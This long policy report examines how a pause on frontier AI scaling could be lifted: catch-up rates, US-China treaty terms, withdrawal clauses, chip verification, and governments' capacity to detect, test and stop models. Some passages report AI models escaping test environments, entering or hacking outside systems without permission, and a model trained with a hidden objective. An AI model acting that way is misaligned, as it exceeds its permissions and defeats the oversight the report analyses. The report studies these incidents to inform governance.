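Carlsmith uses an estimate of eight months for T, with a range of 5 to 14. At eight months, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute catches up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Across the range, the developer with a tenth needs between 17 months and nearly four years.

It could also happen faster, because developers keep making gains after the main training run, for example through better tools and prompting. MacAskill and Moorhouse add these gains, which Anthropic has informally estimated at another factor of three a year. A developer who made all of them too would need only about a year to do it with a tenth of the compute. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause if less work and compute go into them, but automated research might have the opposite effect.

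A hold keeps the most capable AI at the same level while defenders prepare for it, but it also shrinks their lead by letting less advanced developers catch up. Bernardi and colleagues want to use that lead by having frontier models find and fix vulnerabilities before weaker, widely available models can exploit them. Once the other developers catch up, defenders no longer have better models, though they may still have far more compute to run them on. Unless the hold also covers those developers, anyone who wants defences in place before attackers have equally strong AI has to finish them before that happens.

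Toner is not confident that buffers will be long enough. She does not like society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil. Toner does not propose a hold, but this is a good reason for one, because it would keep new threats from arriving at the frontier while people dealt with existing ones.

### Does waiting withhold the best tool?

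Much of the work of getting ready is intellectual, such as finding flaws in software, designing vaccines, working out how to verify a treaty and advising officials. Aligned AI would be good at this work, and stronger aligned AI would be better. A government that forbids stronger AI until the work is complete is therefore refusing the best available help. Some of what people do in the meantime may also be wasted. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who think people should start preparing now, agree that searching for new drugs by hand has limited value if AI is about to transform drug discovery.

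Stronger AI could help with politics as well. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine AI negotiators that share their governments' secrets with each other, reach a deal and then forget everything but the terms. Barak suggests AI monitors could see far more classified information than any human watchdog, because their memories could be erased afterwards. Economic growth might help too, since richer societies seem to invest more in safety and fight fewer wars. During a hold, attackers catch up with defenders and the world stays exposed to its existing dangers. If all of this is right, a society that has solved alignment but is worried about its readiness should resume scaling quickly.

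This is a powerful objection, but it assumes that AI's help will arrive before the trouble it causes. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some of the trouble to come first. AI may be able to help people seize power, or damage public debate, before it can help society deal with either. Other work takes years however good the advice is, since governments have to negotiate treaties and officials serve out their terms. Amodei also lists more time for public deliberation as a benefit of pacing. A better model can inform that deliberation, but people would still need time to make up their minds.

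Models at the held level may also be strong enough for much of the work. Barak notes that many hospitals and city halls cannot afford full-time security staff to install updates and configure systems properly. AI agents could do these jobs, which are more tedious than difficult. Some defences Toner suggests, such as stockpiling protective equipment, need no AI at all. In other cases, people are not using the AI that already exists. MacAskill and Moorhouse reported in 2025 that American and British civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the most powerful publicly available models, and a stronger model would not have helped them until the rules changed.

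A hold could even increase the amount of AI work on defence, because chips that companies now use for capability research could run existing models instead. That would help most with large amounts of fairly routine work, and less with problems that need a discovery existing models cannot make, however many copies are running.

The remaining reply is that people can partly choose which capabilities arrive first. Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, model their approach on climate policy, where governments have sped up low-emission technologies to displace more harmful ones. Funders and regulators could similarly delay or halt technologies that increase a risk while advancing defensive technologies, safety technologies and safer substitutes. For AI, that might mean better vaccines, better alignment methods, and specialised systems that do a job without the full abilities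 of a general agent. The principle is better known by the title of the earlier working paper, *Differential technology development* (2022).

The approach works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are "sometimes viable". The working paper adds that the approach may still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology, so it could apply to AI capabilities that are already available.

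Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration, which emphasizes speeding up protection. Bernardi and colleagues cite him when they recommend that governments encourage AI companies to develop defensive systems and give people access to them. Barak also calls for defensive acceleration because he thinks safer models alone will not prevent catastrophes.

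General-purpose models make this harder. A model that gets better at finding software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, and scaling tends to improve many abilities at once. Developers have more control over what they build around a model. They can collect the data that a vaccine researcher needs, write software that lets a model repair code safely, or give defenders access before anyone else. MacAskill and Moorhouse think bringing a useful application forward by even a few months could matter enormously if everything else is moving fast. But early access creates a political problem, because whoever chooses the defenders also decides who gets the most powerful AI. Barak worries about restricting advanced AI to a favoured few, even when the reason is safety.

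### What has to come first

These replies justify making readiness a condition for resuming only for preparations that would come too late, or be much harder to make, once stronger AI existed. Agreements to share power are the clearest example, since the likely winners will lose interest in sharing once they know they are likely to win. Laws against using AI to seize control of a government also have to come early. Legislators, judges and journalists need early access to strong AI too, because they would have to notice an attempt. Barak thinks legislatures and courts have adapted to AI much more slowly than the executive branch they are supposed to check.

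A defence belongs on this list if the next model would make some irreversible attack much easier and the defence would take longer to build than the adaptation buffer allows. Governments also need working risk evaluation and capability restraint before they allow the next step. Without them, nobody could reliably tell that the step had been a mistake, or prevent another mistake.

Other preparations can go on while capabilities rise. Barak expects any massive economic effect of AI to come with massive growth, which could pay for a larger safety net, though he thinks the policies would be better if governments worked them out before a public backlash. A government might pass the law and set up the payments first, then raise the amounts as the economy grew. It could also keep training officials and improving disease monitoring during scaling. For work like this, attaching a condition to each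 relaxation of the hold makes more sense than stopping all scaling until the work is complete. Carlsmith favours a similar structure for safety, in which restraints continue to apply at each new level of capability and developers have a realistic way to meet the standard for the next one.

Some defences may need stronger AI than the hold allows. Barak hopes that AI will eventually help to prove mathematically that complex, widely used software is secure. MacAskill and Moorhouse see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to arrive late. Requiring such defences before a hold ends could be circular, since people might be unable to build them until it ends. A government could allow a specialised system for building them, or relax the hold by one step under close supervision. But it should first ask for evidence that people have seriously tried to build them with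 existing models, because companies that want to resume scaling have an interest in saying that only a stronger model will work.

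## Does resuming need an international agreement?

Whether resuming needs an international agreement depends on who has paused. If one company or country pauses on its own, its rivals can use the time to catch up, so the size of its lead limits how long it can wait. If countries pause together under a treaty, they already have an agreement and need to decide its terms for resuming.

### How long one country can wait

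A company that stops alone has very little time before rivals catch up, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the whole United States stopped, it would have somewhat longer. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one capability index. On that index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier.

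The lead may be shrinking. Epoch AI also reports that the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, have been only four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. The lead also varies by field. In a test of hacking ability, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

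Other reports make the two countries look almost level. Caixin Global (2026) cites a gap of 2.7 percent from Stanford University's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3 percent. These figures measure the gap in performance, but anyone planning a hold needs to know the gap in months. A small gap in performance can still mean a lag of a year, because a model from last year can score nearly as well as a new one on a test that is easy for both.

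In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that even the gap in months may be the wrong number, and ask what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. Some of China's capability is homegrown, but some comes from America through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Lifland and colleagues similarly expect an American slowdown to slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil from and less worth stealing.

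Suppose American progress slows to a fraction p of its ordinary pace and Chinese progress to a fraction c. If c is larger than p, a lead of L months lasts

t = L / (c − p)

months. If the United States stops completely and China carries on as before, a seven-month lead lasts seven months. If China can manage only half its usual pace without new American models to learn from, the lead lasts 14 months. If America goes at half pace and China at three-quarters, it lasts 28.

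Nobody knows the true value of c, but the distribution of chips gives some evidence. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance every eight months, China, with about a seventh of America's compute, should be nearly two years behind. Even if halving takes only five months, the fastest rate in Carlsmith's range, China should be 14 months behind. Its actual lag is about half that. American inputs could explain the difference, though Chinese developers may also have better algorithms or use a larger share of their compute for training.

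Distillation is more useful for catching up with a model than for passing it. During a hold, Chinese companies could keep distilling the American models that stayed in use, but those models would not improve. So China might catch up fairly quickly and then slow down. An American government that accepted parity could therefore maintain the hold longer than one that insisted on staying ahead.

A country that stops alone can therefore only set conditions it can meet in several months, or perhaps a year or two. An international agreement is hard to reach in that time. Governments signed a framework convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and needed two more years to agree on binding limits, even though much less was at stake.

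### Terms for moving up together

Countries that pause AI scaling together can also resume it jointly. Each increase in the compute cap could apply to every member on the same date, so nobody would gain by being first to declare the conditions met.

Because algorithms keep improving, a fixed compute cap would gradually relax the hold without the parties having decided to relax it. At the eight-month rate, a developer with 10^24 FLOP could after two years match a model that would have needed 8 × 10^24 at the start, so the parties would have to cut the cap to an eighth of its original level to keep capability constant. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest that an expert panel revise the cap with the help of broad capability tests. The panel could adjust it whenever a model reached a known level of performance with less compute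 than before.

An equal cap also removes most of the leader's advantage. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would mean giving up the American lead in AI, and an American president would probably want something in return. China would worry that inspectors who check how a company uses its chips may also learn the company's secrets.

Countries outside the agreement could upset the schedule. Scher and colleagues estimate that a deal between the United States and China, without global enforcement, would last only a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up. They propose offering other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries that refused to join would face sanctions, visa bans and export controls on chips and, if necessary, the disruption of any project aimed at superintelligence. An agreement on resuming would also need a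 rule for what happens if these measures fail. Members could respond to an outsider by raising the cap together, which would be much safer than each leaving the agreement to respond alone.

States could also set up a joint project and let only that project go past the cap. It would not have to race anyone, so its members could balance safety research against progress as they thought best. Finke rates this condition high on verifiability but low on precedent and on how much sovereignty it leaves to states. Governments might hesitate to create an organisation that could become powerful compared with any one of them. If the agreement requires a particular state to take part before the hold can end, that state gains considerable influence over how long the hold lasts.

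A joint project would still have to decide when its next model was safe to build. It would decide under better conditions, but it would need much the same evidence of readiness.

### Checking that nobody jumps ahead

Frontier training needs thousands of specialised, expensive chips, which come from a small number of suppliers. This is why inspectors have a chance of verifying a cap. In the scheme that Scher and colleagues outline, governments would:

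- find the chips that already exist, using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice;
- track every new chip from the factory, so that none disappears on the way to a data centre;
- monitor the chips in use, mainly to tell whether they are running existing models or training new ones.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would add controls to the hardware itself. A chip might stop after a set number of operations, need a licence to keep working, or connect only to a fixed group of other chips, which would make it hard to assemble a large secret cluster. They acknowledge that some of these controls are not ready to use.

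Some chips would escape the count. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. Even at $100,000 apiece, that would be 30,000 chips, enough to worry about. But those smugglers were evading American export controls, which China has no duty to enforce. Under a treaty, inspectors would look for smuggled chips both where they are shipped from and where they arrive.

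Better algorithms are a more serious gap, because an idea needs no data centre and doesn't show up in a chip registry. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect forbidden research, but those methods work much less well in countries where people are afraid to speak. Inspectors might also have trouble telling when a permitted use of chips is advancing research. If a company ran thousands of copies of an existing model to work on better training methods, its chip use would look the same as serving a customer. The company could come out of a hold with a large advantage without having failed an inspection.

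Finke adds that verifying a limit may take very different methods from verifying the conditions for lifting it. Inspectors who can confirm that China has kept to the cap by counting chips would not learn whether its hospitals are ready for an engineered virus. Another government would need different inspectors to find that out, and China would have to let them in.

### How treaties let their members out

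Finke surveys treaties on weapons and the environment to see how an AI agreement might end. None of them defines when the treaty has achieved its aim and can end. They mostly specify how long the treaty lasts and how a dissatisfied member can leave.

| Treaty | Planned duration | Notice for leaving | Reason required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | To the end of 1936, then until a member gives notice | Two years | None |
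| Non-Proliferation Treaty, or NPT (1968) | 25 years at first, now indefinite | Three months | Extraordinary events |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months | Extraordinary events |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Three months | Extraordinary events |
| Ozone convention (1985) and Montreal Protocol (1987) | No end date | One year, after the first four years | None |
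| START, on nuclear arsenals (1991) | 15 years, with five-year extensions | Six months | Extraordinary events |
| New START (2010) | Ten years, with up to five more | Three months | Extraordinary events |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | No end date | One year, after the first three years | None |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | Twelve months | Extraordinary events |

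Two of Finke's details are wrong. Article X of the NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal, not the six he gives. Japan left the Washington treaty less than 15 years after it was signed, not at the end of a 24-year period. Its notice in December 1934 ended the treaty for all five members at the end of 1936.

Some of these treaties lack success criteria because they are meant to be permanent. Nobody plans to bring back biological weapons once they are eliminated, so the ban has no natural end. Most supporters of a capability hold expect to lift it, but they have little precedent for how to do so.

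"Extraordinary events" is a loose test for withdrawal, and the member that wants to leave decides whether it has been met. The usual wording refers to events that have "jeopardized the supreme interests" of the country. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, saying that the treaty hindered its defence against terrorists and rogue states. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 1993, reversed it before the notice period ended, and withdrew again in 2003. Many members still do not recognise that withdrawal, but North Korea has built nuclear weapons anyway.

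Finke recommends that members of an AI agreement give four months' notice before withdrawing. He imagines a country outside the agreement, previously well behind, that acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build a data centre. Members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale frontier data centre takes 12 months, but one company finished a frontier facility in about four, so he uses the shorter figure. Four months is fairly short by ordinary standards, since only about 28 percent of the 86 international agreements in a study he cites had notice periods of that length or less.

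The reasoning is sound for a member that needs to react quickly, but a notice period also gives everyone else time to respond. If the United States gave notice, China would have four months to persuade it to stay or to prepare for a race. A departing superpower already has data centres and could start training the day the notice expired, while an outsider would have to build one first. This favours a longer notice period, at least for the largest members. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. He bases this partly on the relative success of the Washington treaty. That is odd support, because the treaty let members leave without giving a reason and ended when one of them left.

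If an agreement has no exit clause at all, general treaty law fills the gap. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) covers it in three articles:

- **Article 54** lets a country leave, or the parties end the treaty, either as the treaty provides or at any time if all the parties consent.
- **Article 56** covers treaties that say nothing about ending or leaving. No party may withdraw unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies that they may. A party that has this right must give at least 12 months' notice.
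- **Article 62** deals with a fundamental change of circumstances. A country can rely on one only if the parties did not foresee it, if the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and if the change radically transforms what they still have to do.

Finke thinks Article 62 is most likely to come up when an outsider gains a realistic chance of overtaking the members. But the drafters of an AI treaty would certainly foresee this, as Finke does, so a country could hardly claim later that the parties had not foreseen it. If the drafters want it to be a reason for leaving, they should write it into the treaty. The United States has also never ratified the convention, although it accepts much of it as customary law. In any case, Finke expects great powers to comply mainly for the sake of their reputations, unless each side can physically switch off the other's AI data centres.

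### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) reported that Washington had announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. After the leaders met in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. The Chinese account mentioned keeping AI "always under human control", according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, added that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November 2026).

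This is far from an agreement on resuming, or even on stopping. The two governments have announced no cap, no count of each other's chips and no inspections. The incident channel might be the most useful part, because a government that hears about the other side's accidents has a better idea of when to slow down. But the channel works only if both sides report honestly, and neither has committed to any action in response to a report.

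The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wrote beforehand that nobody should expect the September session to produce an AI treaty. It wanted the two sides to share their fears of losing control of AI and begin discussing explicitly how to moderate the speed of development. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare verification measures. This work is useful even without a treaty, and it would save months if the two governments suddenly wanted one.

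Chips are one of the main obstacles to an agreement. In the September essay that called for a slowdown, Amodei also urged the US government to block sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China, and to act against smugglers. China's commerce ministry responded with hostility, and the headline *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) sums up its view. If America has to slow down alone, chip controls help by making its lead last longer. But they make an agreement harder to reach, since China is unlikely to trust a slowdown that comes with measures to keep it behind. Still, Washington could offer to ease the controls in return for inspections, which may be one of the few offers that would interest Beijing.

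### A veto or a race

The case for requiring an agreement is that resuming without one would bring back the situation that made the hold necessary. If the United States started training stronger models on its own, China would have a strong reason to do the same as fast as it could. Finke describes companies that want, or say they want, to go slower and spend more on safety, but cannot because others would overtake them. Governments would be in the same position, and would be under pressure to ignore whatever people had learned about readiness during the hold.

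The argument against requiring an international agreement to resume is that it gives any one state a veto. A country that was behind in AI could refuse until it had caught up. One that feared unemployment at home might refuse for decades, and another might withhold consent until it won a concession on trade or territory. If the agreement has no other rule for ending, Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires the consent of all parties, so even the smallest could refuse.

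If a country has stopped alone, there is a decisive objection to making it wait for an agreement, which is that other countries gain a veto over when it resumes. If America promised not to resume until China signed, China could wait, and after about seven months it would have little left to negotiate for. A country that has stopped alone would do better to seek an agreement by a set deadline and be ready to resume at a slower pace if none is reached.

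The veto is weaker under a treaty, because a blocked member can give notice and leave. With Finke's notice period, one stubborn government could delay the others by four months, after which they would have to choose between waiting and racing. The exit clause therefore limits both the veto and the protection against a race, and no drafting can avoid this while great powers are free to leave.

However, the parties can choose what happens when they disagree. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out conditions for relaxing the hold. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties could not accept the conditions, they could agree to extend the hold by two years; otherwise it would end. Read literally, this lets a government that wants to resume block both the conditions and the extension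 until the hold runs out. A rule that kept the hold in place until everyone accepted the conditions would instead favour governments that wanted to wait. Governments would be less willing to sign that version, but it suits dangers that could cause irreversible harm.

Finke also suggests that the agreement of some designated members could be enough. This would keep small countries from withholding their agreement to get something in return. It would not help with the United States and China, since either could restart the race alone and both would have to be designated members.

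So the two governments would have to agree on the rule for resuming before they stopped scaling, while each still wanted something from the other. America could offer to give up its lead, and China could offer to let inspectors in. Once the hold had begun and the lead was gone, America would have much less to offer, and the two sides would be arguing over the terms when one of them was getting impatient to resume.

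## What must governments be able to do before stronger systems are built?

An agreement on resuming scaling will work only as well as officials apply it. A government could sign an excellent treaty and then fail to notice that a domestic company was training a forbidden model. Overseeing frontier AI involves five tasks: learning that someone is building a model, testing it, judging the results, stopping or restricting it if necessary, and responding when something goes wrong anyway.

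The first four tasks depend on one another. If an agency does each properly nine times out of ten, and its failures are independent, it will stop a dangerous model only about two times in three (0.9^4 ≈ 0.66). An excellent testing laboratory achieves little if nobody has the legal power to act on its findings. A readiness condition should therefore test each task and then the whole sequence. The table shows roughly what that would take.

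| Task | Staff, access and computing power | Legal authority | Exercise to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn of the model | A few inspectors and chip specialists; training plans, chip and electricity records; little compute | A duty to report large training runs; inspections; protection for whistleblowers | A cooperating company secretly starts a run, and observers time how long inspectors take to find it |
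| Test it | Machine-learning engineers, biologists and hackers; the model without its safeguards, ideally with weights and training data; chips to run many copies for weeks | A right to demand access before and after release | Evaluators have a fixed time to find a fault that someone has planted in a model |
| Judge the result | Senior technical staff who answer to neither the company nor its political friends; all the test results; little compute | A written standard and a named official who must decide | Two teams judge the same results separately, including some from harmless models |
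| Stop or restrict it | Lawyers and engineers; a record of who holds or hosts the weights; little compute | Orders that take effect at once, with a fast appeal | A company withdraws a model everywhere by a deadline, and inspectors look for remaining copies |
| Respond to an incident | A team on call day and night; logs from companies and victims; reserved chips for analysis | Compulsory incident reports and emergency powers | An unannounced drill in which AI agents appear to have escaped a test |

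### Finding out in time

The European Union has the clearest rule on notification. Its AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model reaching 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. The Commission may therefore hear about a model before training ends. But a capable model can stay below the threshold, as DeepSeek-R1 did with less than half that much compute.

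Chinese regulators tend to get involved before release rather than during training. Under rules from 2023, companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Regulators have already registered hundreds of services. But the rules exempt models that aren't offered to the public, so a company could train a much stronger model for its own research without registering it.

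In the United States, an order by President Biden required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instead lets developers ask the government whether a model they are working on is advanced enough for review, but doesn't require them to. Britain's AI Security Institute has also relied on developers' cooperation rather than a legal right to be told about new models.

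### A month with the model

The main American testing body is CAISI, part of the Department of Commerce. In 2024 its predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major models before and after release. Trump's order of June 2026 adds a separate voluntary review, in which the government can have access for up to 30 days before the developer shares the model with other "trusted partners", and public release may come later. An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company could offer three days and still meet the terms.

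The review covers only models with advanced hacking abilities, so it would not cover a model that could help someone build a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. CAISI does some work on other dangers. In October, for example, Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, published a test of chemistry risks through a partnership with the centre (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026; CAISSI is the centre's new initials).

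How much evaluators can find depends heavily on their access. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find what was wrong with it. The three teams with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. This was one exercise with one fault, but it suggests that a government that can only query a model may miss its most important faults.

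A government could test its own evaluators with the same kind of exercise, but it would have to repeat it many times. Evaluators who found the planted fault in ten exercises out of ten might still be missing about a quarter of such faults, because a team that catches 74 percent has a 5 percent chance of ten successes in a row. They would need 29 straight successes to show with 95 percent confidence that they catch at least nine in ten. Even then, planted faults may be easier to find than unintended ones.

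Few governments could run such a programme today. Congress made up to $10 million available to CAISI's predecessor in 2024, while Britain launched the forerunner of its institute in 2023 with £100 million. The British institute has published more. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) notes that the British institute's first trends report drew on tests of more than 30 frontier systems. The European Commission has said that its AI Office has more than 125 staff, but they also handle research funding and industrial policy. Anthropic moved almost as many technical people into alignment and related work in a single reorganisation this autumn.

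CAISI's head, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, without a public explanation (Collins, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, 2026). In the autumn CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump adopted "super intelligence" as the official term for AI. By November the "tiny" division had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). As recently as April it had estimated how far a Chinese model trailed the frontier, the kind of information a government needs during a hold.

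Some of the work may have moved to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. It has a key role in the voluntary programme, and one of its top officials wants access to "all" models, but its deputy director would not say which companies are taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). The NSA is expert in hacking, but outsiders cannot check how good its tests are, and it is an odd choice for questions about biology or deceptive models.

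### Powers on paper and powers in use

A test result matters only if someone has decided what would count as a failure. Under the executive order, the director of the NSA sets the capability threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the measurement process is classified. Models that cross the threshold are eligible for review, but the order does not specify what finding would be serious enough to delay release. It also rules out using the review as a basis for compulsory licensing.

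The framework that puts the order into practice might fill this gap, but the White House has kept it private. Companies reviewed a draft in Washington on 4 August, as Forlini reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The government finalised it that month but had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them, but this does not apply to the procedure or the standard for passing. Unless the government publishes both, outsiders cannot tell whether a model passed or whether every company faced the same rule.

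In June, the United States nevertheless put export controls on two of Anthropic's frontier models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This effectively took them off the market until the company had worked with officials to strengthen their security. The episode is the best evidence that Washington can act quickly when it wants to. But officials had to use a trade power designed for other purposes, and the company cooperated. It is much less clear what would happen if a company challenged the controls in court, or if anyone could already download the model.

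The European Union has broader powers but much less experience using them. The AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, require changes, and have it restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines for general-purpose models can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2026. A timed withdrawal exercise would be especially useful in the EU, because a recall would involve companies and data centres that are mostly outside Europe.

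The White House Accord on Super Intelligence creates no state power at all. Trump signed it on 29 September with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
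- an independent external auditor or evaluator who does the same;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

These are sensible arrangements, and the outside auditor could be valuable. But the reports go to the company's own board, and the accord adds no regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei, who signed it for Anthropic, called it only "a start". The accord mentions possible future laws but sets no date or condition for them.

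### When something goes wrong

Much of what the public knows about this year's escapes from test environments comes from the AI companies. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own. Voluntary disclosure is better than none, but it lets the company decide when the government learns of an incident.

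In October a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). Such a warning may work on companies that want good relations with the White House. To meet a readiness condition, the government would also need a deadline for reports, a penalty for missing it, and staff who know how to respond to a report at any hour.

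Governments could practise this the way health agencies practise for outbreaks. In April 2026 the World Health Organization ran Polaris II, an exercise that tested how countries shared information, mobilised staff and coordinated across borders during a simulated outbreak. An AI version could begin with unexplained traffic from a data centre. Organisers would time how long officials took to identify the model, reach someone at the company who could shut it down, and warn other possible victims.

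### What the readiness assessment counts

Qiao and colleagues have made the broadest attempt so far to compare governments' preparations. Their assessment, for a programme of the World Internet Conference, covers 24 countries, including the United States, Britain, China and three members of the European Union. They ask 130 yes-or-no questions about public evidence, such as whether a country has a channel for reporting AI incidents. They use the answers to place each country in one of five tiers on each of 22 indicators. The top two tiers, S and A, count as "relatively stable arrangements". They do not give countries an overall score or ranking.

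The results suggest that governments are better at making rules than at carrying out the practical tasks of oversight:

| Indicator | Share of the 24 countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Identifying and monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Responding to incidents and learning from them | About 40 percent |
| Adversarial testing and safety audits | Under 40 percent |
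| Sharing risk information and holding exercises across borders | Under 30 percent |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Reducing risks and controlling deployment | About a fifth |

The last row is the closest to a power to stop or restrict a model, and a fifth of 24 is about five countries.

The assessment tries to separate rules from practice by requiring a record of enforcement, not just a law, for indicators about enforcement. But the bar for a good tier can be low. On laws and policies, a country can reach tier A if its legislature has received a bill on AI and a regulator has held one meeting about a particular AI product. A dedicated budget of $1 million meets the budget indicator just as one of $100 million does. France, Germany and Italy get credit for EU rules, although for general-purpose models they depend largely on the same office in Brussels.

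Because the researchers use only public evidence, the American review framework would get little credit even if it worked very well. They acknowledge that failing to find evidence of an arrangement does not prove it is missing. The assessment is useful for finding gaps, but it cannot show that any government would pass a planted-fault exercise.

### Do officials need to match the companies?

One objection to requiring state capacity is that governments may never have it. Companies pay far more, know their own models best, and have stronger unreleased systems to help them. If readiness requires officials to understand frontier AI as well as its developers do, a hold could last forever.

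Bank supervision suggests a more realistic standard. Examiners need to see the books, ask awkward questions and make the bank prove that it is sound, but they do not have to be better traders than the people they supervise. In the United States, federal examiners work full-time inside the largest banks, and national banks fund their main supervisor through fees. A similar fee on AI companies would let an evaluation agency grow with the industry without waiting for Congress to increase its budget.

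Amodei wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, which would bring this arrangement to AI. They could follow a training run as it happened, examine early versions of a model and read internal warnings. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems this year. Evaluators with an employee's access might have seen those warnings and told someone who was not trying to launch a product.

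Embedded evaluators count as state capacity, though, only if they report to a public body that can act. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 shows why. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed, about three times as many as its peers. Supervisors had the access and expertise to identify many of the problems but were too slow to force the bank to fix them.

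Bank supervisors also have advantages that AI evaluators lack. They have seen many banks fail, they have agreed on measures such as the ratio of capital to risky assets, and they can close a failed bank on a Friday and reopen it under new management on Monday. There is no such routine for a model that has copied itself elsewhere. So the banking example answers the objection about expertise fairly well, but it does not show that good supervision would be enough for much stronger AI.

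### Capture and misuse

Evaluators who spend years inside a company may start to see things its way, or hope for a job there. Banking has this problem too. David Beim, a finance professor who reviewed bank supervision for the New York Federal Reserve in 2009, found staff who were too deferential to the banks. American law now makes senior examiners wait a year before working for a bank they have recently supervised. AI agencies would need similar rules for both staff and contractors. The government's new chemistry test, for example, comes from Scale AI. Meta bought nearly half of that company in 2025, and the test might be used to assess Meta's models. The test may still be good, but someone with no ties to Meta should check it.

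A testing agency can also come too close to politicians. CAISSI staff now report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which raises concerns about the centre's independence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there. A president who controls both the tests and the decision could hold back a critic's model and approve a friend's. There is no public evidence that politics motivated the June controls on Anthropic's models. But because the standard is unpublished, a company would have trouble proving favouritism, and the government would have trouble showing that it had acted fairly.

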